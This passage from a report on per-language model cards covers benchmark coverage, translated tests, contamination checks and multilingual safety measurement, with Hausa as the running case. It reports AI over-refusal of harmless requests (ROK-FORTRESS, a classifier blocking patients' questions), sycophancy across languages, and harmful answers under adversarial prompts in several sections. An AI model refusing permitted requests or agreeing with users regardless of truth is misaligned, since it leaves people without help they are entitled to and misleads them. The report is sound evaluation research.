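A card should never show a missing result as a blank or a zero, or leave the row out. In *Inherited Weights*, which compares token counts for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Câmara (2026) marked Tucano's results for some non-Latin scripts "n/a". Tucano's tokenizer had replaced up to half of the text in these scripts with a marker for unknown text, which lowered the counts and would have made the model look efficient in languages it could hardly read.

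A provider should write "not tested" when it has not run a test and "not applicable" when the test makes no sense for the language. An outsider who compiles a card should write "not reported", because the provider may have run the test without publishing the result. Both should also state how many languages each average includes. If the provider of Model A left out Hausa, for example, the model's average would rise from 85% to 90%.

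### EvalCards

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, proposed a short form that comes close to a language-level card. It has five parts:

- the types of input and output tested, such as text or audio
- the number of languages tested and their codes
- capability results, each with the ability, test, metric and prompting method
- safety results in the same format
- notes from the developer

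Developers choose their own tests, publish the card wherever people access the model, and update it with each major version. Dhar and colleagues included the language field because claims about "training" or "support" do not establish that anyone has tested a language. They filled in cards for three models:

| Model | Languages tested, according to the card | What the developer had published |
|---|---|---|
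| OLMo 2 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI | 1 (English) | Scattered results, with one safety average for six tests |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, from Alibaba | 66 | A list of 119 training languages, but no clear list of tested ones |
| Gemini Flash 2.0, from Google | "N.A" | A list of languages the model was "trained to work on" |

The languages on the Qwen card had to be worked out by looking up what each benchmark contained, and even this careful count is slightly off. The card gives a total of 66 but lists 65 codes, three of which are for Chinese. The Gemini card has "N.A" in the language field but includes a speech test with 21 languages mentioned in its label. The form also uses "N.A" for missing metrics and prompting methods, so a reader cannot always tell what is missing or why.

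The form's bigger weakness is that it does not connect languages to scores. The Qwen card lists Swahili and 11 capability results, but none of the results is for Swahili. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested whether people find the cards useful.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the model and test combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. They argue that new forms duplicate work for developers, so their system fills in cards automatically from existing records and accepts incomplete cards. It also traces each score to a particular part of a test, and the same method could link scores to languages. Automation would save work, but it cannot recover results that providers never published.

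### A sample card for French

The card below adapts the EvalCards form to one language and one model, Claude Opus 5.5. The results come from Anthropic's language page and Serval. "Not reported" means neither source gives a result.

| Field | Published result | Needed for a complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Language | French (fr), Latin script | Regional variety |
| Model | claude-opus-5-5, maximum effort setting | Results at cheaper settings |
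| Language fidelity | Not reported | Share of answers entirely in French, with the checker and its exceptions |
| Task accuracy | 99.3% of the English score on Global-MMLU, with at most 1.7% of questions excluded | Actual French and English scores, number of questions and confidence intervals |
| Translation into French | Not reported | Score, test set, source language and method of averaging |
| Translation from French | Not reported | The same details, with the target language |
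| Instruction following | Not reported | Share of answers that meet every requirement |
| Fluency | Not reported | Native speakers' ratings, number of raters and share of lowest ratings |
| Token premium | 1.45 (95% interval 1.44 to 1.47) | Results for other kinds of text, such as conversations |
| Tokens for the news text | About 122,000 in French and 84,000 in English | Price at current rates |
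| Safety | A separate block on the same card | Results for the model and the finished product |

Serval got the token counts from a free Anthropic tool, and Anthropic says the tool's counts are estimates. The clinic could use the same tool to count tokens in its own Hausa messages.

French is one of the best-resourced languages, yet the card has no evidence about how well the model writes it. The knowledge test only required the model to understand questions and choose answers. A buyer who saw the 99.3% without the empty rows could easily mistake it for a rating of the model's French overall. A Hausa card from the same two sources would contain no results, so the clinic would have to run its own tests or ask Anthropic for results before relying on the model.

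## Are the available tests good enough to support such a card?

Anthropic could add a Hausa row to its language table without writing new questions, because Global-MMLU already has a Hausa version. Most of the other results missing from the French card would be harder to produce in Hausa. A provider needs a suitable test for each field, and in many languages nobody has written one.

Uppadhyay and colleagues, whose paper also scored model releases, measured the shortage by auditing 51 multilingual benchmarks. Many of these bundle several sets of questions, and together they contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. The researchers sorted the languages into six classes by how much data exists in each language. The ten languages in the top class have tests for a median of 14 types of task, such as translation, mathematics and coding. The 160 languages in the three lowest classes typically have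 tests for only one to three.

Coverage also depends on whether researchers have taken an interest in a region. Sub-Saharan Africa has tests in 62 languages, more than any other region, mainly because of projects dedicated to African languages. Oceania has over 1,400 living languages, but the audit found tests in only two of them.

In their audit, Uppadhyay and colleagues write that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, but they also give the number as 48 of 219, which is 22%. Their April 2026 draft probably explains the mismatch. There they reported 48 languages (22%) in a single dataset and 82 (37%) in a single benchmark. They seem to have changed "benchmark" to "dataset" when revising, but kept the old percentages. The better figure for a single dataset is therefore 22%. Nobody can check a model's score against a second test in those 48 languages.

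They also put safety data at roughly 25 rows, where a row is one dataset in one language, but their chart of task types implies about 100. The chart shows safety's share of the rows in each class of languages, and the top class alone accounts for about 25 safety rows. The researchers are still right that safety tests are scarce where data is scarce, since only about eight of the 100 rows belong to the two lowest classes.

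### What translation does to a test

Test makers translated 56% of the rows from English and partly adapted another 8%. Only 36% contain material that people wrote in the language itself. The original share is higher when counting datasets, at 53% original and 35% translated, because a translated dataset usually covers more languages and so accounts for more rows. Languages with the least data depend most on translation. About 20% of their rows are original, compared with about 40% for the languages with the most data.

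Translating tests has advantages. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) points out that professional annotators are scarce in low-resource languages, so without translation those languages may have no test. Translation also lets researchers ask the same questions in every language, which they must do to isolate the effect of language on a model's answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had 6,000 prompts translated across ten languages to test for this effect in *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* (2025).

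But a translated question often keeps English word order and phrasing, which linguists call translationese. A model may answer such questions well and still misunderstand a patient who writes the way people in Kano speak. Translated tests also omit topics that their English-speaking writers didn't think to ask about, such as local medicines, laws and customs.

Some questions carry English-speaking assumptions that even a perfect translation preserves. Suppose a first-aid test written in the United States includes this invented question:

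> Which number should you call in a medical emergency?
> A. 112
> B. 411
> C. 811
> D. 911

A test question can be translated into flawless Hausa and still have the wrong answer for Nigeria if the translator leaves the answer key unchanged. Suppose a question asks which number a patient should call in an emergency, and the key says D. Nigeria's national emergency number is 112, which is option A. A model that answers A loses the point, while one that answers D gains it despite sending a Nigerian patient to the wrong number.

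Checking the translation would not reveal this problem. A local editor could change the answer key to A, but a Hausa speaker in Niger may need yet another number, so the question must also name the country. If five questions in 100 have a problem like this, a model that always answers correctly for Nigeria can score at most 95%.

### How much better are native tests?

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) gives some evidence that local tests are more informative than translated ones. Scores on localised benchmarks correlated at 0.68 with local people's judgements of the models, compared with 0.47 for translated benchmarks. The difference is substantial, but even with a correlation of 0.68, a model could easily do well on the test and disappoint its users.

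*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents a knowledge test in English and ten Indian languages, drawing on regional and state exams. It includes topics that an American exam would leave out, such as local history, festivals and law. But its published question counts show that about a quarter of the questions are translations, including more than four-fifths of those in Punjabi. A card that reported a Punjabi score from MILU as the result of a test originally written in Punjabi would be misleading.

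Uppadhyay and colleagues also mistakenly describe IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages including Hausa, as native. Human translators produced it from existing English tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Their Hausa is probably better than a machine's would have been, but the questions still come from English. The clinic should therefore treat a good IrokoBench score much like a good Global-MMLU score, as evidence that the model can answer general questions in Hausa but not that it knows anything about Nigeria.

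Scores on native tests are hard to compare across languages. If a model scores 80% on Hindi exam questions and 70% on Tamil ones, the Tamil exams may be harder. A native test can also be culturally shallow, for example if it consists of Wikipedia trivia. A good card would use a translated test to compare languages and a native one to judge whether the model is useful in each.

The best native tests start from what people in a community want to ask. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, took this approach to evaluate models for India in 11 languages, and a related paper from the project applied it to healthcare chatbots. A Hausa version of that work would suit the clinic better than any general exam.

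Broad coverage is much easier to get by translating existing tests or having a model write new ones. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) describes a leaderboard that scores models in up to 200 languages, but most of the tests it uses, including MMLU, were originally written in English. *MultiWikiQA* (2025) describes a reading test in more than 300 languages, with questions written by a language model. Volunteers were asked to rate how natural 50 questions in each language sounded and to ignore whether the questions were answerable. That check can catch clumsy wording but not errors in the answer key. Better models should make this method more reliable, but someone who knows the language still has to check the answers.

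### Has the model already seen the questions?

A model may score well because its training data included the test. For multilingual tests, removing exact copies from the data is not enough. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model that has memorised a question in one language can get an inflated score on its translation. A provider could delete every Hausa question from its training data but leave in the English originals.

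The researchers looked for contamination with two methods. The first, STAMP, relies on the idea that a model does better on wording it has memorised than on a paraphrase. They had Qwen 3.5 397B write nine paraphrases of each question and compared seven models' results on the original and new wordings. They flagged a model in a given language if the gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

The Data Contamination Quiz instead tests whether a model can recognise a question's original wording. GPT-4.1 made four altered versions of each question by swapping in synonyms. The model being tested then had to pick the original from a list of options, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, the researchers first ran the quiz without the original, then placed the original in positions the model had tended to avoid.

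| Test | Released | Model-language pairs flagged by STAMP | Quiz recognition in English | Quiz recognition in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (spotting paraphrases) | November 2019 | 67.9% | 47.6% | 30.1% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | October 2022 | 45.5% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| AfriMGSM (mathematics, African languages) | May 2024 | 21.0% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| MILU | November 2024 | 0.0% | 37.9% | 18.6% |
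| Global-MMLU | December 2024 | 1.7% | 26.1% | 16.6% |

Both methods give strong reason to distrust PAWS-X and MGSM. MGSM is one of the three multilingual tests that providers cite most often, so contamination may well have inflated some published scores.

STAMP flagged none of the 77 combinations of model and language for MILU, but it may be too insensitive to find a modest leak. At the researchers' 5% threshold, it should have flagged about four by chance even if no model had seen MILU. In the quiz, by contrast, the models recognised MILU's English questions nearly twice as often as guessing would predict.

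Timing helps explain the low rates for newer tests. Llama 3.1 came out four months before MILU, so Meta could not have trained it on the published test, although some of the exam questions may already have been online. Three of the other six models came out only a month after MILU. All seven are open-weight models, and none is among the strongest today. The results are therefore not evidence that newer closed models, such as those in Anthropic's table, are free of contamination on Global-MMLU.

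Findings also conflict on whether FLORES, a widely used translation test, has leaked into training data. Previous studies found signs of contamination in all seven models they examined, while STAMP flagged only 1.2% of its model-language pairs. The methods test for different things, and neither result is conclusive. This is a problem for language cards because translation is the most widely tested ability in low-resource languages. A leak could also affect reading scores, since one popular reading test takes its passages from FLORES.

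#### Why detection is weaker in low-resource languages

Both methods depend on another language model to rewrite the questions, and that model may write Amharic or Hausa badly. In the Amharic part of AfriMGSM, GPT-4.1's altered versions differed from the originals by only 5.8%, compared with 48.1% in the English part of Global-MMLU. When the versions are nearly identical, even a model that had memorised the test would score close to chance on the quiz. Misspelled versions make the quiz too easy, because a model can reject them without having seen the original.

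Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore warn that low-resource languages may look less contaminated only because the methods work less well in them. They also found that the quiz results depend on the test name in the prompt. When they presented the same 100 English questions under the names AfriMGSM and MGSM, one model's recognition rate changed by 23 percentage points.

A provider can do better than outsiders because it can search the training data directly. It should search for the English originals and for translations, not only for exact copies in the language on the card. The card should state what the provider searched for and what it found.

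### Hausa, Swahili and French under closer inspection

Safety datasets often cover a dozen or more languages, and a provider may cite one as evidence that it has tested its model in all of them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked what these datasets contain for Hausa, Swahili and French. For each language in each dataset, they recorded 31 details and compared the dataset paper's description with the downloadable files.

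They found 20 datasets with 25 language portions: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French. These three languages alone match the 25 rows that Uppadhyay and colleagues listed for all languages.

The closest comparison between languages comes from UbuntuGuard, a safety dataset in which Hausa and Swahili were processed the same way. UbuntuGuard machine-translated policy documents and conversations, and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score on an automatic measure of translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa policies only 66.37, but both were released. Automatic scores can be unreliable in Hausa, but the Hausa conversations scored 93.31 on the same measure, so the policies probably have a real problem. For each language, a single native speaker had checked 20 samples.

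Some of the Hausa data described in papers is not available. TukaBench, which tests whether models can be talked into harmful answers, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 have been released. NaijaOffens describes 17,150 labelled tweets that were never published. Onuoha and colleagues say they dropped NaijaOffens for this reason, yet they still count it among the seven Hausa portions, so a provider could obtain six at most.

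The larger number for Swahili is also misleading, because several datasets reuse the same tweets. One, with 101,014 labelled items, merges three earlier collections. A provider that tested a model on two of these datasets might report the results as independent confirmation even though many of the questions were the same.

Onuoha and colleagues then sorted the data into six kinds of harm:

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
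|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

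The most worrying entry for the clinic is self-harm. People often write about suicide indirectly, and the researchers found no Hausa data for testing whether a model recognises such messages. They also found nothing in Ajami.

Even the native Hausa data on hate speech and harassment has limited use on a card. It consists mostly of social media posts that people have labelled as hateful, abusive or harmless. A provider can use them to test whether a safety classifier recognises abuse, but not how a model would answer a patient who asks for something dangerous.

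The amount of data in a language does not explain every gap. Swahili has native data on political misinformation because researchers collected tweets about an election, while French has none. The audit also acknowledges that only one person rated each language portion and that its search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed relevant Hausa data. But a provider that claims safety testing in Hausa can be expected to name the data it used.

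### Which fields can a provider fill today?

The table below applies this evidence to the proposed card's quality measures and safety block for French, Hausa in Latin script, and a typical language that appears in only one of the audited datasets.

| Field | French | Hausa (Latin script) | Language with one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a translated text exists |
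| Language fidelity | Yes | Yes, if speakers check a sample | Only if software can identify the language reliably |
| Translation quality | Yes | Yes, with a note on contamination | Only if the dataset tests translation |
| Task accuracy | Yes | General knowledge, from translated questions | Usually not |
| Instruction following | Yes | Probably only with a new test | Usually not |
| Fluency | Yes, with native-speaker raters | Yes, with native-speaker raters | Yes, if the provider can find raters |
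| Safety | Yes, but only translated data for some harms | A few harms, and not self-harm | Almost never |

Each result should come with the test's release date, any contamination check, and the origin of the questions in that language (native, translated by people, translated by machine, or written by a model). These details help readers decide how much weight to give a score. Because contamination tends to raise scores, a high score on a contaminated test is weak evidence of ability, but a low score is still a useful warning.

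Uppadhyay and colleagues worry that poor evaluation can create "the appearance of inclusion while masking shallow support". A card filled with scores from translated exams could do this. Leaving those scores out would be worse for many languages, since a translated test may be the only evidence available, but a provider should report each score only under the ability the test measures, which for Global-MMLU is general knowledge.

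Where no suitable test exists, the field should read "not tested", with the reason. On the clinic's card, that would apply to self-harm in Hausa and to every field for Ajami that the provider has not tested separately. To replace the self-harm entry with a result, the provider would need Hausa-speaking clinicians to write realistic messages and judge the model's replies.

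## How should safety in each language be measured and reported?

Once clinicians had written such messages, the provider would have to decide what counts as a safe reply. Declining is right when someone asks for help to poison a neighbour. It is wrong when a patient writes that she has swallowed too many tablets, because she needs to know where to get help. The provider should therefore publish the rules its graders follow, and its card should report at least four rates:

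| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Harmful-answer rate | Harmful answers ÷ all answers to risky requests |
| Harmful-answer rate under attack | Harmful answers ÷ all answers to adversarial prompts, which try to get around the safeguards |
| Over-refusal rate | Refusals ÷ all harmless requests |
| Invalid-answer rate | Irrelevant, incoherent or missing answers ÷ all answers |

Risky requests include attempts to misuse the model and messages from people in danger. For a message about an overdose, a bare refusal should count as a harmful answer.

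### Refusals and unusable answers

A model that refused everything would do well on most safety tests, so a harmful-answer rate means little without the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a safety test in English and Korean, pairs each of its 1,235 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar topic. One harmless request is "Should I use ammonia or bleach or both to clean my toilet?" A model that refuses to answer could leave someone to mix the two, which produces toxic gas. Of the 14 models tested, Solar Open, from the Korean company Upstage, gave relatively little harmful content but refused about 19% of the harmless requests. Some models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English.

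Unusable answers can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a provider sends the same 500 risky requests in English and in Hausa. In English, 12 answers are harmful and 488 are safe. In Hausa, 10 are harmful, 390 are safe and 100 (20%) are off topic or make no sense. Hausa looks safer, with 2.0% of answers harmful compared with 2.4% in English. But among usable answers, the Hausa rate is 10 out of 400, or 2.5%, which is slightly higher than the English rate.

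How often this happens depends on the language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade 1.9 million answers in ten languages. The grades ran from 5 for a safe refusal to 1 for detailed help with something harmful, with 0 for invalid answers. Only 0.7% of the answers were invalid or missing. They also checked whether xAI's Grok models looked safer in other languages only because the models had failed to understand the requests. That explained 2.2% of the answers, and correcting for it changed the harmful-answer rate by less than one percentage point. The share of invalid or misunderstood answers could be much higher in a language that a model understands poorly, and graders have to sort the answers anyway, so reporting it takes almost no extra work.

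A card should also state how many times testers tried each prompt. Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt ten times and found that answers varied more in low-resource languages. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The card should therefore specify whether the reported rate is the share of answers that were harmful or the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer.

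### The model and the finished product

The clinic's patients would use the finished product, with its safety classifiers. Suppose the model alone gives 20 harmful answers per 1,000 risky requests in both English and Hausa. If the classifier catches 15 of the 20 in English but only five in Hausa, English speakers see five harmful answers and Hausa speakers see 15. A test of the model alone would show no difference between the languages.

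The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends testing the model and the product separately. The Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the classifiers or both. A provider that tests only the product can find a failure without learning which part to fix. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the brief covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking.

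Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) found in *UbuntuGuard* that some open classifiers do much worse in African languages. They started with questions written by doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned the questions into rules for a chatbot, and two other models wrote conversations in which the chatbot followed or broke them. Google Translate then put the rules and conversations into ten African languages, including Hausa. The classifiers had to decide whether the chatbot had broken the rules. The scores are again F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

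| Classifier | Everything in English | English rules, African-language conversations | Everything in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (OpenAI) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-3.1, a general model used as a classifier | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

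The larger OpenAI classifier's performance dropped far more than the smaller one's, so a provider cannot assume that a bigger classifier will lose less performance in other languages. PolyGuard is the only classifier in the table with no drop, but it was the weakest in English, so looking only at the change from English would again mislead a buyer.

Both OpenAI classifiers did better when the rules stayed in English, but DynaGuard did better when they were translated. A company that writes its own rules could try them in English before paying for translations. When everything was translated, selected models misjudged 24% of the Swahili cases and 44% of those in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

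Part of the drop may come from poor translations, although Abdullahi and colleagues discarded any pair in which either the rules or the conversation scored below 70 for quality, leaving 278 of the 468 Hausa pairs. The conversations are also synthetic. Anyone can download these classifiers, but they may differ from the ones that OpenAI or Anthropic run in their own products, which only the companies can readily test in isolation.

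A safety block for the invented Baobab 2.1 could look like this:

| Hausa, Latin script | Model alone | Product with classifier version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 12 of 600 (2.0%) | 6 of 600 (1.0%) |
| Harmful answers to adversarial prompts | 48 of 600 (8.0%) | 30 of 600 (5.0%) |
| Invalid answers to direct requests | 54 of 600 (9.0%) | 54 of 600 (9.0%) |
| Refusals of patients' harmless questions | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 30 of 500 (6.0%) |
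| Harmful answers to messages about self-harm | Not tested | Not tested |

The classifier halves the number of harmful answers to direct requests, but it blocks 25 harmless questions that the model would have answered. The clinic could not tell from the product's figures alone that the classifier causes most of the refusals. The last row matters most to a clinic, and a provider might be tempted to leave it out.

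### Is safety still weaker outside English?

In 2023 and 2024, several research teams found that models gave harmful answers more often in languages with little training text. MultiJail, a test from that period, contains 315 requests in each of ten languages. Lee and colleagues repeated it on 13 newer models. For each model, they subtracted the average harmful-answer rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese from the average in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A positive figure means the model was less safe in the three low-resource languages.

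| Model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Across the 13 models that Lee and colleagues tested, the harmful-answer rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. Three models account for nearly all of this difference, and the average gap for the other ten is about zero. Two of the three, Llama 3.1 8B and EXAONE 3.5, are small models from 2024, although the paper describes all 13 as releases from 2025 and 2026. The third, Mistral Large 3, is the only recent large model with a wide gap. The gap is within one point for the frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.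 The paper concludes that this is also true of Google's, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points.

The paper also reports that the overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). This is hard to reconcile with a sample of 81,900 answers, since a 2.3-point difference would be highly significant if each answer counted separately. In any case, an average over such different models is of little use to someone choosing one of them. A difference near zero also does not show that a model is safe, because it can be equally unsafe in every language.

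#### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues tested the same prompts on 16 models, most of them small and cheap, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at several randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. English was the least safe language for 22 of these: all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. Different settings of one model tend to behave alike, so the count by model, six of the 16, is more informative. Grok models gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict.

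The result also depends on the test. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight OpenAI configurations were new to this group, and eight Grok ones were no longer in it. A provider could therefore choose the test on which its model looks safest, which is a good reason to name the test on the card and keep using it for later versions.

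MultiJail has flaws that affect both studies. A language model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems or worse in 106 of 945 translations. In one, a request about hot-wiring a car became a request about warming it. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in one language than in English, so these errors probably do not account for the overall pattern, but they could still distort a score based on a few dozen prompts.

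#### When translated attacks lose their force

In the main part of *ROK-FORTRESS*, models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. Lee and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much harmful content it contained and how serious that content was. The average score was about 10 points lower in Korean. When they replaced the adversarial prompts with short, plain requests for the same information and counted how often models complied, the average difference between the languages shrank to about 0.9 points.

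That small average combines opposite results. The closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 points on average, while five open-weight models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that many of the adversarial prompts became less effective in translation because experts had refined them in English against mainly American models. New prompts written by a Korean speaker might be more effective. A card that reports only translated adversarial prompts could make a language look safer than it is. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that native speakers do this kind of testing.

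#### Small models and the least-resourced languages

The evidence of weaker safety is strongest for small open models. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six of them in 38 languages. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The models did not write anything. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated which the model found more probable, using the average log-probability per token:

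score = (log *P*₁ + log *P*₂ + … + log *P*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *P*₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token of the reply, and *n* is the number of tokens. Dividing by *n* keeps the longer reply from scoring lower merely because of its length.

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Five least-resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
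| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The table shows how often four of the models preferred the agreeing reply. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, did as well in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, as in the high-resource group. It did far worse in the last group, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Careful work on particular languages can evidently close the gap for those languages without helping other languages.

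The method used by Shah and colleagues does not fully isolate a model's preferences from its command of the language, although they argue that it does. A model that could not read Khmer at all would have no basis for choosing between the replies and might pick the agreeing one about half the time, so rates of 57% could mean that the model is guessing. Several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is harder to explain by guessing alone. But a preference between two fixed replies is only indirect evidence of what a model would write to a user.

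For Hausa, the closest evidence comes from inside the models. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared the internal activity that harmful and harmless prompts produce in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activity for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction *e* that other researchers have linked to refusal. They did the same in Hausa to get *h*, and calculated how much of the English signal carried over:

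share retained = (*h* · *e*) ÷ (*e* · *e*)

The dot is the dot product, which measures how far two directions agree. For direct Hausa translations, the share was 1.0% in Qwen2.5, −0.6% in Mistral and −1.6% in Llama. For Swahili, the share was 27% in Llama but negative in the other two. These figures suggest that English safety training barely carries over to Hausa in such models. They do not measure how often the models give harmful answers, since a model might refuse through a different internal mechanism. Larger models may also behave differently. The project also produced Hausa versions of an existing set of harmful questions, which native speakers corrected and adapted to local usage. The researchers plan to release them, which would ease the shortage of Hausa safety data.

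In these studies, the strongest closed models of late 2025 show small average safety gaps between English and the languages researchers test most. The gaps are wider in some open models and classifiers, and probably in languages with very little text. The studies therefore no longer support a general claim that models are less safe outside English. None of them measured how often a leading model gives harmful answers in Hausa, and all predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the clinic cannot infer a Hausa result from them.

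### Kinds of harm

A single safety score for Hausa could also hide a weakness in one kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues found that prompts about theft and weapons were more likely than those about discrimination to become harder for models to handle safely in another language. Shah and colleagues found that the subject made little difference. Mistral 7B's rate of agreement was 28.8 points higher in the least-resourced languages than in the high-resource ones on dangerous topics, and 29.0 points higher on neutral topics. Abdullahi and colleagues found that classifiers made somewhat more errors on politics (6.5%) and on culture and religion (6.3%) than on health (5.7%) or education (5.3%), even in English.

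These results are hard to combine because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others, so an overall rate is still informative. But the clinic needs results on self-harm and medicines in particular, and good results on weapons would be a poor substitute.

Each category needs enough test items to be worth reporting. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 Hausa messages about self-harm, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of harmful answers still runs from 0% to about 7%. A model card should therefore give the number of items next to each rate. It should also say whether local experts helped define the category, since words that are harmless in one country can be a threat in another.

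### How errors by LLM judges create and hide gaps

Providers rarely have enough speakers of each language to grade thousands of answers, so they use LLM judges. In early 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes compared such a judge with human raters in a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The network had prompts from three existing benchmarks translated and ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The ten languages ranged from English, French and Mandarin to Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The judge rated each answer's safety and relevance separately and flagged outright refusals. Members of the network then reviewed the answers in the languages they knew.

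The judge's results looked fairly similar across languages, with some exceptions in categories such as privacy. According to the network, human reviewers disagreed with the judge in several languages, such as Telugu and Farsi. The Frontier Model Forum, drawing on a fuller report of the exercise, says the disagreements were largest in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so providers should not assume that judges are reliable in every well-resourced language. The Forum also says that safeguards against adversarial prompts were consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

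The exercise was more useful for finding problems with the method than for ranking languages. The reported results come from one run per language, some languages had few reviewers, and the reviewers wanted more detailed grading rules because the existing ones could be interpreted differently even within one language. Both models are also old now.

An unreliable judge can make a model appear less safe in one language than in another when it is equally safe in both. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time in both English and Hausa, and a provider grades 10,000 answers in each language. In English, the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). In Hausa, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%.

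| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 190 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 98 of 9,800 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Total flagged | 288 | 650 |
| Reported harmful-answer rate | 2.9% | 6.5% |

The model appears more than twice as dangerous in Hausa, although the true rates of harmful answers are equal. Three-quarters of the flagged Hausa answers are safe. When harmful answers are rare, false alarms cause most of the error in the measured rate because there are so many safe answers to flag by mistake.

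Judge errors can also hide a real gap between languages. If the true rate of harmful answers in Hausa were 4%, and the judge caught only half of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe answers, the measured rate would be 3.0%. That is almost the same as the 2.9% measured for English, where the true rate is 2%.

A provider that knows how often its judge errs can correct for it:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

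For the 6.5% in Hausa, this gives (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), which is 2%. The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the provider estimated the false-alarm rate at 4% instead of 5%, it would get 3.3%. Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because a random sample of 300 answers would contain only about six harmful ones. The provider would need a much larger sample, or a separate set of answers that Hausa speakers had already labelled as harmful.

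#### How well judges agree with people

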